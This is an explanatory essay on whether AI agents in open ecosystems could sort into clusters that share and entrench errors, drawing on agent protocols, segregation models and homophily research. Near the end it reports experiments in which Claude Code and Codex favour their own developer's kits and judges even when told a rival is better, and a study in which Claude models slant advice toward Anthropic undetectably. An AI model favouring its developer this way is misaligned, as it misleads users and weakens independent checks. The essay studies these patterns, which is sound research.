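# Could autonomous AI agents sort into like-minded clusters that entrench shared errors?

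## The question and the chain of claims behind it

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to decide what to do at each step of a multi-step task. Agents write software, search the web and buy goods, and they increasingly encounter agents run by other people and companies. An open agent ecosystem is a setting where agents from different parties can find and deal with one another and with outside tools. Agents there often have some choice about which tools to use and whom to work with. Over time, those choices might divide the population into groups of similar agents, and such a group might keep making a mistake that an outsider would have caught.

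*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research linking cryptography and AI, already raises part of this worry. It discusses whether agent ecosystems should reward diversity to protect against contagion and correlated failure, since AI agents seem to have less natural diversity than people. A further question is whether agents would make such failures worse by choosing which agents they interact with. A "yes" depends on several claims, any of which could be wrong.

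### Model, wrapper and policy

On its own, a language model takes in text, puts out text and retains nothing from one call to the next. The software around it, called the wrapper, turns it into an agent by adding standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of tools with descriptions and some form of memory, and by running it in a loop. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, the agent acts on an outside tool or service, the result comes back, and the cycle repeats. The loop can also include a search for new tools, in which an agent that lacks what it needs queries a directory and adds what it finds to its working set.

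Terminology varies. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes "scaffolding" (the instructions, tool descriptions and memory) from the "harness" (the loop), but notes that many developers use "harness" for everything except the model. "Wrapper" covers both. The glossary defines an agent's policy as the probability that it takes each possible action in a given situation. The model and wrapper together determine the policy, so the same model can behave very differently with different prompts, tools or memories.

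An agent's lineage is the family its model belongs to, defined by developer and shared base model. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that almost all of them depend on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Agents with the same lineage can still have different policies. For example, two purchasing agents may both run on Claude, one instructed to take the lowest price and the other to reject any supplier without a recent audit. They will often disagree about what to buy.

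### A purchasing agent with three choices

Suppose a furniture maker's AI purchasing agent has to buy 10,000 cabinet hinges. Such agents exist. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* (2026), a white paper from the purchasing-software vendor Keelvar, reports that agents now operate 90% of sourcing events on Keelvar's own platform.

The agent picks a service that rates suppliers, a seller's agent to negotiate with, and another agent to review the order before any money moves. Suppose the first agent's model wrongly treats a quality certificate in a parent company's name as covering every factory the parent owns. If the rating service runs on the same family of models, it may make the same mistake and give the supplier full marks. The seller's agent, also from that family, doesn't correct the error, and the reviewer repeats it and approves the order. The hinges then come from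 a factory that nobody has inspected, even though four systems have handled the order.

The four systems have correlated errors, meaning their mistakes fall on the same cases more often than they would if each system erred independently. If the purchasing agent and the reviewer each miss one bad certificate in ten, and do so independently, both miss it one time in a hundred. If they miss the same ones, the reviewer adds nothing and the rate stays at one in ten. A reviewer from another lineage (a cross-lineage check) might do better, but only if it misses different certificates.

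In a population of thousands of such agents, a cluster is a group whose members deal with one another much more than with outsiders. Sorting happens when choices about who joins, stays and leaves divide the population into groups of similar members. The misreading of certificates is entrenched if it persists because the agents that could correct it share it or endorse it, or because nobody consults them.

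### How agents find tools and one another

The purchasing agent would probably reach its rating service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. Whoever offers a tool runs an MCP server, which on request returns a list with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The model picks from this list. MCP is widely used. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though this figure doesn't show how many agents use MCP.

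The July 2026 version includes an optional call that lets an agent check what a server can do before using it, but the agent must already know the server exists. Jimenez and colleagues point out that the base protocol has no means of finding servers, so someone has to configure the addresses in advance. A separate MCP Registry, a central catalogue of public servers, partly fills this gap.

The negotiation would probably run over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025 for passing work from one agent to another. Each agent's operator publishes an "agent card" at a fixed web address, giving the agent's name, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), explains that a routing agent reads the skills when it decides where to send work, which makes the examples listed there closer to product copy than to documentation.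 The protocol treats agents as opaque, meaning that partners cannot see each other's tools, memory, plans or models. This complicates any theory in which agents choose partners by lineage, because they would have to infer lineage from hints such as the provider's name, the writing style or how the other agent behaved last time.

Agents can find each other's cards through a registry. The one described in Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* accepts both A2A cards and MCP tool lists, validates them and indexes them for search. Marketplaces also let agents trade. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market with customers' agents on one side and businesses' agents on the other. Every agent registers with a central server and can then search, send messages, propose orders and pay. The hinge buyer would search for hinge makers, question a few of their agents about certificates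 and delivery, collect proposals and pay for one.

Agents also use shared forums such as Moltbook, which Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) likens to a Reddit for bots. Agents post, comment and vote there while their human creators watch. Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026 and, in a statement reproduced by SiliconANGLE (2026), highlighted its way of "connecting agents through an always-on directory". A purchasing agent could learn a supplier's name on such a forum without running a search.

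### Who does the choosing

The market is less free than all this may suggest. *Problem Statement for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Akhavain, Moussa and King, 2026) describes discovery today as relying on proprietary directories and manual configuration. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* likewise lists direct configuration, where a developer writes the partner's details into the program, as a normal way to connect one agent to another. Jimenez and colleagues distinguish five settings by who controls the set of things an agent can find, and the hinge buyer's freedom to choose differs a good deal between them.

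| Setting | Who controls what the agent can find | What the hinge buyer could still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Curated set | The company that supplies the agent | Which of the bundled tools to call |
| Local context | The furniture maker's own administrator | Which approved tool or agent to use |
| Known partner | The partner, which publishes its own agents | Which of that partner's services to ask for |
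| Federated consortium | The member organisations, by agreement | Any member's agent |
| Free-form search | No single party, though a search engine or directory sits in between | Anything the search turns up |

Even when an agent chooses freely from a list, other parties influence the choice. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own understanding of the situation, and adds that a human should always be able to refuse a call. So the developer or administrator draws up the list, the model picks from it, and the user may veto the choice. Outside parties can also limit the options. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that existing terms of service and laws give online platforms almost unlimited discretion to block agents. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) foresees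 "agentic walled gardens", in which a firm offers its assistant for free but restricts whom it may talk to, and contrasts them with an open web of agents that no single company controls.

In October 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a charter for a group on agent discovery. IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) limits the group's work to how a client learns what an agent offers and how to reach it. It excludes ranking, matchmaking and selection, the steps at which an agent's preference for its own kind would enter. For now, whoever builds the registry, the wrapper or the model decides how those steps work.

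### The five claims

The worry comes apart into five claims:

1. Agents choose their tools and partners.
2. Their choices track lineage or policy.
3. The choices add up to clusters.
4. Members of a cluster share errors.
5. Dealing mainly with one another keeps those errors alive.

The argument needs every claim in the chain to be true. If each claim had a four-in-five chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have only about a one-in-three chance of being true.

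The claim that agents choose their tools and partners would be false if developers and users turned out to fix nearly all of them in advance. It would also be false in practice if the model's choices made no difference to which agents dealt with one another. A researcher could test this by replacing the model's pick with "take the first result". If the same agents still ended up dealing with one another, the directory would be sorting them, and the model's preferences would be irrelevant.

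A controlled comparison could test whether choices track lineage. The purchasing agent would choose between two reviewers with the same price, record and description but different underlying models. If it picks the reviewer from its own lineage no more often than another lineage's agents pick that same reviewer, the claim fails for lineage. (A parallel test would hold the model fixed and vary behaviour, to check for policy.) The comparison with other agents' picks is needed because every agent might prefer the strongest model on offer. That would push the population towards uniformity, but it would not be homophily, the tendency of similar agents to form more ties, or treat each other better, than chance would produce. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied homophily by giving agents human attributes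 such as gender or political orientation and asking them to pick connections. Agents could have preferences over such labels without having any preference over lineage.

A real preference need not produce clusters, because price, availability or the turnover of suppliers may outweigh it. But even a mild preference may be enough to produce them, as in Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhoods. Evidence of clustering would come from a record of who deals with whom across a whole population, compared with the right baseline. If 60% of agents run on one family of models, 30% on a second and 10% on a third, random pairing already puts 46% of ties within a family (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). If the observed share is no higher than agents would reach by picking at random from the options open to them, there is no clustering by lineage to explain.

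Shared errors are the easiest part to measure. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) does this by marking each agent right or wrong on the same cases and correlating the records. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a reason to expect shared errors. Agents differ only in their context, wrapper and model, so where these are alike, a bad decision by one is likely to be a bad decision by many. Anthropic also expects agents in the wild to vary more than agents in a laboratory, since they will arrive with different histories. The claim fails if two members of a cluster go wrong together no more often than a member and an outsider do. This can happen even when errors are strongly correlated. For example, if every lineage misreads the certificate, choosing a reviewer from outside the cluster won't help the furniture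 maker.

The last claim is that clustering makes shared errors last longer. Agents that share a mistake may still lose it quickly, because hinges fail, customers complain, and someone rewrites the agents' instructions. A researcher could test this by planting the same error in two populations made up of the same agents, one that deals mostly within its groups and one that mixes freely, and measuring how long the error lasts in each. Equal survival times would refute the claim. It is worth taking seriously partly because human trade has reputations and courts to catch misplaced trust, while Anthropic observes that agents so far have no equivalent and no colleagues who remember them.

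### Sorting, monoculture and influence

Sorting is easy to confuse with monoculture and its opposite, polyculture. In a monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, nearly everyone relies on the same model or on models that behave alike. In a polyculture, different decisions run on different algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, formally analysed monoculture in cases where many decision-makers, such as employers or lenders, rely on one algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question several of the standard objections to monoculture, so whether it is bad is open to dispute.

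A population of agents can look diverse overall even when it has sorted into clusters. Suppose a hinge market has a third of its agents on each of three model lineages, and every agent buys from, sells to and seeks review from only its own third. A regulator who counted models would find variety, but no order would ever be checked by an agent from another lineage. This is easier to fix than a monoculture, because the market already has agents that could provide an outside check.

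Influence runs in the opposite causal direction, with agents growing alike because they deal with one another. The purchasing agent might read a forum thread about certificates, save the advice to memory and from then on misread certificates the way the regulars do, though it never sought out anyone similar to itself. In both cases, an observer would afterwards see similar agents in contact with each other. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that telling the two causes apart from observation alone takes strong assumptions. It helps somewhat to compare agents when they first connect, before they have had long to influence each other. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) does this for language-model accounts known as Chirpers, comparing each account with the ones it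 follows at the time of following. Even then, both accounts may have been reading the same posts for weeks, which could already have made them alike.

An agent's lineage, the family its model comes from, makes it easier to tell sorting from influence than any trait available for people. Talking to other agents can change an agent's memory, and so its policy, but not its lineage. If ties follow lineage, influence between the agents is an unlikely explanation, unless operators are swapping models on their partners' advice. The rival explanation to rule out is that a developer's default setting produced the ties.

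## How mild preferences can separate a population

The claim that agents' choices produce clusters draws on theory much older than AI agents. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) lists several causes of segregation: the practices of organisations, specialised communication systems, correlation with some other variable, and the interplay of individual choices. He then studies the last of these. His best-known result is that a population can segregate even if its members would accept a good deal of mixing.

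### Schelling's checkerboard

Red and blue agents stand on the squares of a large board that also has some empty squares. Nobody changes colour. The model repeats three steps:

1. Pick an agent at random and look at its neighbours, the agents on the eight squares around it.
2. Work out what share of them have the agent's own colour.
3. If the share falls below a fixed threshold, move the agent to the nearest empty square where it would reach the threshold.

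The run ends when no agent moves any more. *Venues and segregation*, which revises the model, illustrates the rule for moving with wider neighbourhoods. At a threshold of 35%, an agent moves if 6 of its 21 neighbours are like it, and stays if 16 of 24 are.

Agents with a 30% threshold are content to be in the minority, yet the board still ends up almost completely segregated, according to *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026). The starting position partly explains this. When all eight surrounding squares are occupied, an agent with this threshold needs at least three neighbours of its own colour. On a randomly filled board with as many reds as blues, the chance of having two or fewer is 37 in 256, so about one agent in seven wants to move at the outset. When a red agent leaves a mostly blue area, its former red neighbours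 each have one red neighbour fewer, and some of them now have fewer than three. The area it moves to becomes a little redder, which may drive out a blue agent that was only just content. Each move can set off others, and these moves mostly increase segregation because an agent surrounded by its own colour has no reason to leave.

The 30% figure depends on the model's rules. Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2026) tested 54 variants in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*. With Schelling's small neighbourhoods, they also found that separation started near 30%, but when agents looked ten squares in every direction, it usually took a threshold between 35% and 50%. In a random mix, an agent with 150 neighbours nearly always sees close to half of each colour. Fewer than one in a million such agents would have under 30% of their own colour around them, so hardly any would move and prompt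 others to follow. Ten of the variants never separated at any threshold, mostly because agents searched only nearby and either moved without checking the new place or soon gave up. In twenty others, separation appeared at moderate thresholds but vanished at high ones because agents couldn't find a square that met their threshold. Separation returned when Boke and colleagues let agents move for any improvement.

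Cleverer agents would probably still separate. *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (2018) is a game-theoretic version in which agents choose their location strategically instead of jumping at random, and the outcomes look much like Schelling's. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) let a language model decide which neighbours counted as similar. The dynamics didn't change, but only one of the roughly 320 agents used the language model, so it could hardly have affected them.

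### Groups that members can leave

*Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025) uses a setting closer to that of AI agents. It replaces the board with 20 separate communities, which stand for forums or group chats, and spreads 100 agents over them at random. Each agent holds one of two fixed opinions. On its turn, an agent meets ten randomly drawn members of its community. If the share who agree with it is at or below a threshold, it moves to another community picked at random. It can't see in advance who is there, so it never seeks out agents who share its opinion.

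Separation begins at a threshold of about 10%, far below Schelling's 30%. The threshold is the same in the 2026 version, which has 2,000 agents, or about 100 per community. This suggests that the low threshold isn't caused by the small communities in the 100-agent version, where 20 communities average only five agents each and many start out lopsided by chance.

Törnberg works out how often an agent would leave a perfectly balanced group. Each of the ten contacts agrees with it with probability one half, so the chance that exactly *i* of them agree is C(10, *i*)/2¹⁰, where C(10, *i*) counts the ways of picking *i* contacts out of ten. With a threshold below 10%, the agent leaves only if nobody agrees, which happens once in 1,024 checks. At 10%, one agreeing contact no longer suffices:

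P(leave) = [C(10, 0) + C(10, 1)] / 2¹⁰ = (1 + 10) / 1,024 ≈ 1.07%

An eleven-fold rise in the small chance of leaving matters because each agent gets about 50 turns in the 2026 runs. If the group stayed balanced throughout, about 5% of agents would leave at least once at the lower rate and about 42% at the higher one.

But the group doesn't stay balanced. Replacing one half with other shares in the same formula shows how fast the two sides diverge at a 10% threshold.

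| Split in the group | Chance that a minority member leaves, per check | Chance that a majority member leaves, per check |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 60–40 | 4.6% | 0.17% |
| 70–30 | 14.9% | 0.014% |
| 80–20 | 37.6% | 0.0004% |

A group can reach a 60–40 split by chance, and at that split minority members already leave about 28 times as often as majority members. Their departures make the split more uneven, which moves the group to the next row of the table.

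These agents are less tolerant than the 10% label suggests. An agent that leaves when only one of its ten contacts agrees with it needs at least two to stay. Because the share among ten contacts can only change in steps of 10%, every threshold from 10% to just under 20% produces the same behaviour. The result also depends on small samples. If an agent judged a balanced group by 100 contacts, it would find 10% or fewer agreeing with it less than once in a quadrillion checks. An AI agent whose wrapper keeps a long record of past dealings might therefore be much less likely to leave a balanced group than Törnberg's agents, which judge the whole community from ten new meetings each time.

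In the 2026 version of this model, Törnberg adds a feed that reserves some of the ten contacts for members who agree with the agent, as a social media algorithm might. Surprisingly, separation between communities falls sharply, and agents meet more disagreement than before. With a 10% threshold, two reserved contacts are enough to stop every departure. By the same logic, a directory that always listed a few agents of the searcher's own lineage could hold a mixed group together, and a well-meant rule that pushed unfamiliar partners on everyone could break it up.

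Evidence that real groups work this way is thin. Törnberg looked at comments on the Reddit forum r/MensRights from its founding to 2015. The forum became more uniform over time, and users whose language was furthest from its average had a 20% chance of leaving within six months, compared with 13.5% for those closest to it. This fits the model, but Törnberg notes that differences in language may reflect topic or style rather than disagreement, and that people stop posting for many reasons.

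Not every model of groups predicts separation. Schelling's 1971 paper also has a less famous model that divides space into compartments instead of overlapping neighbourhoods. *A dynamical systems model of unorganized segregation* (2018) derives conditions under which a mixed group is stable in this model. When both mixed and separated outcomes are possible, the starting mix determines which one the group reaches.

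### Forums, registries and marketplaces

Törnberg's 2025 paper argues that no such cascade should occur in networks of pairwise ties, like those between accounts that follow each other on Bluesky. When a member moves from one group to another, the mix changes slightly for everyone in both groups. But only the two users involved can notice an unfollow, so no third user becomes more likely to leave. Such a network may still fill up with similar pairs, but Törnberg expects no more similarity than the users want.

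For AI agents, this suggests testing whether one agent's departure changes the mix of agents the others meet. It does on a forum such as Moltbook and in a consortium whose members deal only with one another. If the firms whose agents run on one model lineage leave the consortium, the remaining members' agents no longer meet agents from that lineage.

A plain registry is closer to a set of pairwise ties. When the hinge buyer from the previous section switches to another rating service, every other buyer's search still returns the same list. But if the registry ranks services by past use or by other agents' ratings, each choice affects what later agents see. Marketplaces fall in between. A sale involves only two agents, but when a seller leaves because it can't find suitable buyers, no one else can buy from it either.

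A Schelling cascade is unlikely in much of today's agent commerce, because developers set up the connections one by one. It is more likely in forums and closed consortia, but only if members are free to leave and do so because of who the other members are. If an administrator enrols an agent and it stays until the contract ends, its threshold for leaving has no effect.

### Preference and opportunity

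Clusters can also form when nobody minds who their partners are. In his 1971 abstract, Schelling warned that one usually cannot infer individual motives from aggregate patterns, which applies equally to AI agents. Schelling (1969), in *Models of Segregation*, had already asked how much collective separation reveals about people's preferences and their means of acting on them.

The sociologists Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and James Cook, in a 2001 review of research on homophily, separated the similarity that follows from who is available from any similarity beyond that. A common measure makes the idea exact. If a lineage makes up a share *w* of the population, and a share *H* of its members' ties go to their own lineage, then

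excess similarity = (*H* − *w*) / (1 − *w*)

which is 0 when ties simply follow availability and 1 when every tie stays inside. A lineage with 60% of the agents and 68% of its ties inside scores 0.2. So does one with 10% of the agents and 28% of its ties inside. The raw figures make the large lineage look far more closed, but the two depart from chance to the same degree.

The measure corrects for group size but not for defaults. Suppose that half the agents of every lineage use the reviewer their developer bundled with them, which is always of the same lineage, and the other half choose reviewers at random. The large lineage then has 80% of its ties within the lineage (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), and the small one has 55% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). Both score 0.5, a high value, even though no agent prefers similar agents.

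Economists have run into the same problem with people. In 2009, Sergio Currarini, Matthew Jackson and Paolo Pin modelled friendships in American high schools with two separate biases, one in whom students like and one in whom they happen to meet, and showed how these could generate the patterns in the data. Without such a model, a researcher could not separate the two biases using a record of friendships alone. With AI agents, a researcher can make the opportunities equal. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) reports an experiment in which language-model agents were given random traits, including hobbies, locations and favourite colours. Each agent saw the traits of all the others and could form up to five links. Agents linked with others who shared their favourite colour about as strongly as with others who shared their hobby, but a shared lucky number made little difference.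 Opportunity can't explain this, since every agent saw the whole list. The result shows that models can sort by a trivial label when they can see it, but an agent's lineage is often hidden.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert use an older distinction between status homophily, which concerns more or less fixed traits, and value homophily, which concerns beliefs and attitudes. An agent's lineage resembles a status and its policy resembles a set of values, so an agent might sort by one and ignore the other. Defaults mainly affect sorting by lineage, because developers bundle their own products.

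### When ties and opinions change together

In Schelling's and Törnberg's models, agents move but never change their minds. In 2006, the physicists Petter Holme and Mark Newman published a model in which opinions can change too. At each step, a randomly chosen member of a network either redirects one of its ties to somebody with the same opinion or adopts a neighbour's opinion, and a single parameter sets the probability of each. If members mostly adopt opinions, nearly everyone ends up in one large community that agrees. If they mostly redirect ties, the network breaks into many small communities with different opinions. The transition between these two outcomes is fairly sharp. In both cases, members end up connected only to others who agree with them, so it is impossible to tell from that outcome alone whether sorting or influence produced it.

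*Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (Malhotra, 2026) simulates a richer version, in which agents divide their attention between credible and false information and learn only from neighbours whose beliefs are close to their own. Malhotra ran one scenario twice. In the first run, agents replaced dissimilar neighbours with similar ones, and in the second, they replaced them at random. The first run produced tighter clusters of belief, so the turnover of ties alone did not account for the result. But in this model, misinformation can also take over the whole population without any clusters forming, when false information damages trust faster than credible information repairs it.

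Language-model agents have gone through a similar process. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes networks of 1,000 agents, most of which started with moderate opinions on a political issue such as gun control. In each round, an agent chose to talk to an existing contact or a stranger, tried to persuade that agent, and then revised its own opinion based on the messages it had received. Neutral agents fell from 40% of the population to between 0.4% and 22.5%, depending on the issue, and between 48.5% and 88.3% of conversations took place within one political camp. When Piao and colleagues replaced the network the agents had built with a random or fixed one, a single camp took over, so the agents' choice of contacts had allowed both camps to persist.

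In the main runs, every agent used ChatGPT, so the population had only one lineage, but it still divided according to what each agent currently believed. Piao and colleagues also instructed a growing share of agents to prefer contacts who agreed with them, and polarization rose with that share. How far this carries over to other agents is uncertain. The researchers told their agents to persuade one another about American politics, and training data is full of people doing that. Two purchasing agents comparing hinge suppliers, by contrast, are trying to answer a factual question, and the hinges' performance will eventually test their answer.

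### When it pays to deal with one's own kind

Sorting is more likely to last if it benefits the agents or their owners. In a 1973 theory of marriage, the economist Gary Becker worked out a condition under which sorting increases total output. Suppose each agent is high or low in some quality and produces something with a partner. Matching like with like gives the larger total when a high–high pair and a low–low pair together produce more than two mixed pairs.

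Whether the condition holds depends on the task. Suppose two agents each get their part of a task right 90% of the time, two others do so 50% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| What the pair has to do | Like with like | Mixed pairs | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must get their part right | 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 successes | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 successes | Like with like |
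| It is enough if either catches the fault | 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74 successes | 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 successes | Mixed |

A production line where one bad step spoils everything favours putting agents of similar quality together. Checking an order falls in the second row, where a good reviewer helps a bad buyer most. Becker's condition therefore gives a reason for dissimilar agents to review one another. Agents of the same lineage might also miss the same faults, which would be a further reason. The quality in Becker's theory runs from low to high, while lineages differ without any such order. Even so, agents that sort by quality could end up sorted by lineage if one lineage were better than the rest at the task.

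Compatibility is a more obvious benefit. Agents built on the same model may use the same terms, lay out data in the same way and need fewer rounds to settle an order. Shared standards such as MCP and Agent2Agent reduce this advantage. A similar partner may also be easier to predict, because an agent can estimate how a copy of itself would respond to an offer by considering its own response. That helps when two agents must coordinate with little communication, but it is not evidence that either is right.

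Similarity can also support trust. Game theorists study this with situations like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, examines agents that see a single number measuring how similar they are to their opponent. An agent has much less reason to cheat if its opponent is likely to make the same choice.

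Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can each be open about problems or hide them. Each gets 3 if both are open and 1 if both hide problems. If only one hides them, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that an agent's partner matches its choice with probability *b* and is otherwise open. Being open then yields 3, while hiding problems yields an average of *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 5, or 5 − 4*b*. Being open is therefore better when *b* exceeds one half.

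*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) develops a general theory of this kind for language models. With zero similarity, its solution is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Full cooperation becomes the only equilibrium once similarity exceeds one half in one of its example games and two thirds in another. Under the paper's description, an exact copy would need the same base model, compressed in the same way, with the same orchestration and the same prompt. Two Claude agents with different instructions would fall short of that, perhaps far short. An agent seeking trustworthy partners on this principle should look for a similar policy and use lineage only as a rough clue to it.

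The gains from complementary skills weigh against all these benefits. In *Heterogeneous Swarms*, Feng and colleagues built teams of different language models by searching for the best arrangement of who passes work to whom and adjusting the models themselves. The method beat 17 alternatives by an average of 18.5% over 12 tasks. Further analysis showed that the teams benefited from the variety of models, though variety accounts for only part of that gain, which comes from the whole method. An outside optimiser put these teams together. Agents that choose their own partners would first have to find out who complements them, which is harder than recognising who resembles them.

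### Where AI agents break the assumptions

Unlike AI agents, the agents in Schelling's model have a fixed colour, occupy one place at a time and can see every other agent's colour.

An operator can change an agent's policy with a new prompt, or its lineage by switching to another model. If an agent fits badly in a group, its owner might therefore change it until it fits, so the group can become uniform without any agent leaving. New prompts can also reduce polarization. When Piao and colleagues intervened in an already polarized population, instructing agents to be open-minded reduced polarization by 11.8%, while restricting them to messages from moderate opponents shifted opinions by only about 2%. This remedy isn't available for human neighbourhoods like those Schelling modelled. For AI agents, it requires someone who notices the problem and controls enough of the agents to fix it, and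 an open ecosystem may well have no one with that much control.

The models keep the population fixed, but AI agents can be copied. An agent can join a second forum without leaving the first, since its operator can run a copy in each. The cascade depends on departures, so this kind of copying would slow or stop it. But a firm could also start a thousand copies of one agent overnight and make a balanced group lopsided without any agent making a choice. Space wouldn't limit agents either. When Boke and colleagues let several agents share a square, those that looked for a satisfactory place gathered in the same spots, and separation became possible at higher thresholds than before.

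Thousands of agents running on the same AI model may also share a threshold for leaving and react to the same event in the same way. Segregation models pick agents one at a time, so the others can adjust after each move. Agents that all react to the same bad review could instead leave at the same time.

Agents also recognise similar partners less reliably, because Agent2Agent hides which model a partner runs on. Wrong guesses make any sorting by model lineage less distinct. In tests by Blando and colleagues, some small language models failed simple questions about which neighbours were similar, while larger ones passed.

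Törnberg's model splits the agents into equal halves, which is also unrealistic. A market might instead have three lineages with 60%, 30% and 10% of the agents. If every group started with that mix and every agent applied Törnberg's 10% threshold to lineage, an agent from the largest lineage would have a 0.17% chance of leaving at each check, compared with 15% for the middle lineage and 74% for the smallest. Agents from the smallest lineage would move between groups almost constantly until enough of them happened to land in the same one, while the largest lineage stayed where it was.

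## Do agents choose tools and services from their own developer?

In Schelling's and Törnberg's models, a slight preference is enough to separate a population, but the modeller supplies that preference. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents have such a preference of their own. Tool choice is the easiest place to look, because a researcher can give agents from two developers the same task and options and compare their picks.

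Coding agents matter most here because their choices last. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write programs, and many of those programs call a language model, for instance to sort emails or rate suppliers. The coding agent picks that model once, and the program keeps using it until someone rewrites the code. If the furniture maker's developers had Claude Code build both the supplier rating and the order review, and it preferred Claude, both would run on the same lineage.

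### What Claude Code and Codex build with

*The Quiet Bundling* (2026) began in a class on AI, where the teacher had used Claude Code to build a "council" of models from five companies. The models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and then a chairman model sums up. Claude Code always made Claude the chairman. The experiments that followed cover about 3,600 decisions by two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 inside Claude Code and GPT-5.3 inside Codex.

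Neither Claude nor Codex meaningfully favoured code labelled as its own. Each graded 25 pieces of Python of varying quality, which the researchers had randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Claude gave about the same marks to code labelled as Claude's and code labelled as Codex's. Codex gave slightly higher marks to code labelled as its own than to code labelled as Claude's. Both gave their highest marks to code labelled as human-written.

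The agents were much less even-handed when choosing what to build with. Each received 25 unfinished programs and had to add a feature that needed an AI model. None of the programs used one yet, so the agent had to choose a software development kit (SDK), the code library a program uses to call a particular company's models. Given a free choice, Claude Code picked Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time and Codex picked OpenAI's essentially every time. If both agents had simply been choosing the best kit, they would have agreed more often.

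The researchers then listed both kits and told each agent that the rival company's was faster and better documented, citing invented benchmark figures. Codex mostly switched to Anthropic's kit, and Claude Code stayed with it 88% of the time.

In a third experiment, the agents had to design evaluation systems for tasks such as certifying an election or arbitrating a contract, and appoint the models that would act as judges. Without a list of candidates, each agent almost always appointed its own model. With a list of four, Codex sometimes chose a different model, and it did so when the prompt recommended one. Claude Code still appointed Claude 92% of the time when the prompt recommended a competitor.

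### The same model without its wrapper

So far, Claude seems more likely than the other model to choose its own developer's tools and services, but the researchers also ran the same Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's programming interface, without Claude Code.

| Decision by Claude Opus 4.6 | Inside Claude Code | Without the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Builds on Anthropic's kit | Over 80% | 22% |
| Builds on Anthropic's kit when told that OpenAI's is better | 88% | 16% |
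| Appoints Claude as judge when told that a competitor is better | 92% | 7% |

Most of the preference therefore came from the wrapper. Claude Code ships with a system prompt and a set of "skills", packages of instructions that load when the agent needs them. One skill, claude-api, loads when the agent works with Anthropic's kit. Its description doesn't tell the agent to prefer Anthropic, but in one reasoning trace the model wrote "I'm Claude and the skill description for claude-api explicitly mentions using it" for such work, and then chose Anthropic.

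In the same trace, the model wrote that the benchmarks "seem designed to push toward OpenAI". It was right, as the researchers had made them up, so some of Claude Code's resistance may have been reasonable distrust of the benchmarks. Such distrust can't explain the free-choice result, which involved no benchmarks.

Removing the wrapper removes the system prompt and everything else in it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the claude-api skill. Deleting only that skill would. In the judge experiment, no trace quoted the skill by name, and *The Quiet Bundling* suggests that the wrapper gives the model a more general idea that it is Claude and should prefer Claude. There is no matching comparison for Codex, so its near-total preference for OpenAI's kit could come from its model, its wrapper or both.

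The bare model preferred OpenAI's kit on most runs, possibly because its training data contained more code written for that kit. If so, removing the wrappers might lead both Claude and GPT agents to build on OpenAI's kit, turning a population divided by lineage into something closer to a monoculture.

### Favouritism in advice

Wrappers can't be the only cause, because some models favour their developer in ordinary conversation. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models questions in which a company's name should make no difference, and varied the name. In one, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini gave a slightly higher probability when the company was Google.

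A model might have read this as a question about the particular company, and that reading can largely explain Gemini's result but not Claude's, which also appeared in tasks with less room for misreading. In one of these, a user has an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can reshape a dull job, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A user who saw just one of these reading lists couldn't have spotted the slant.

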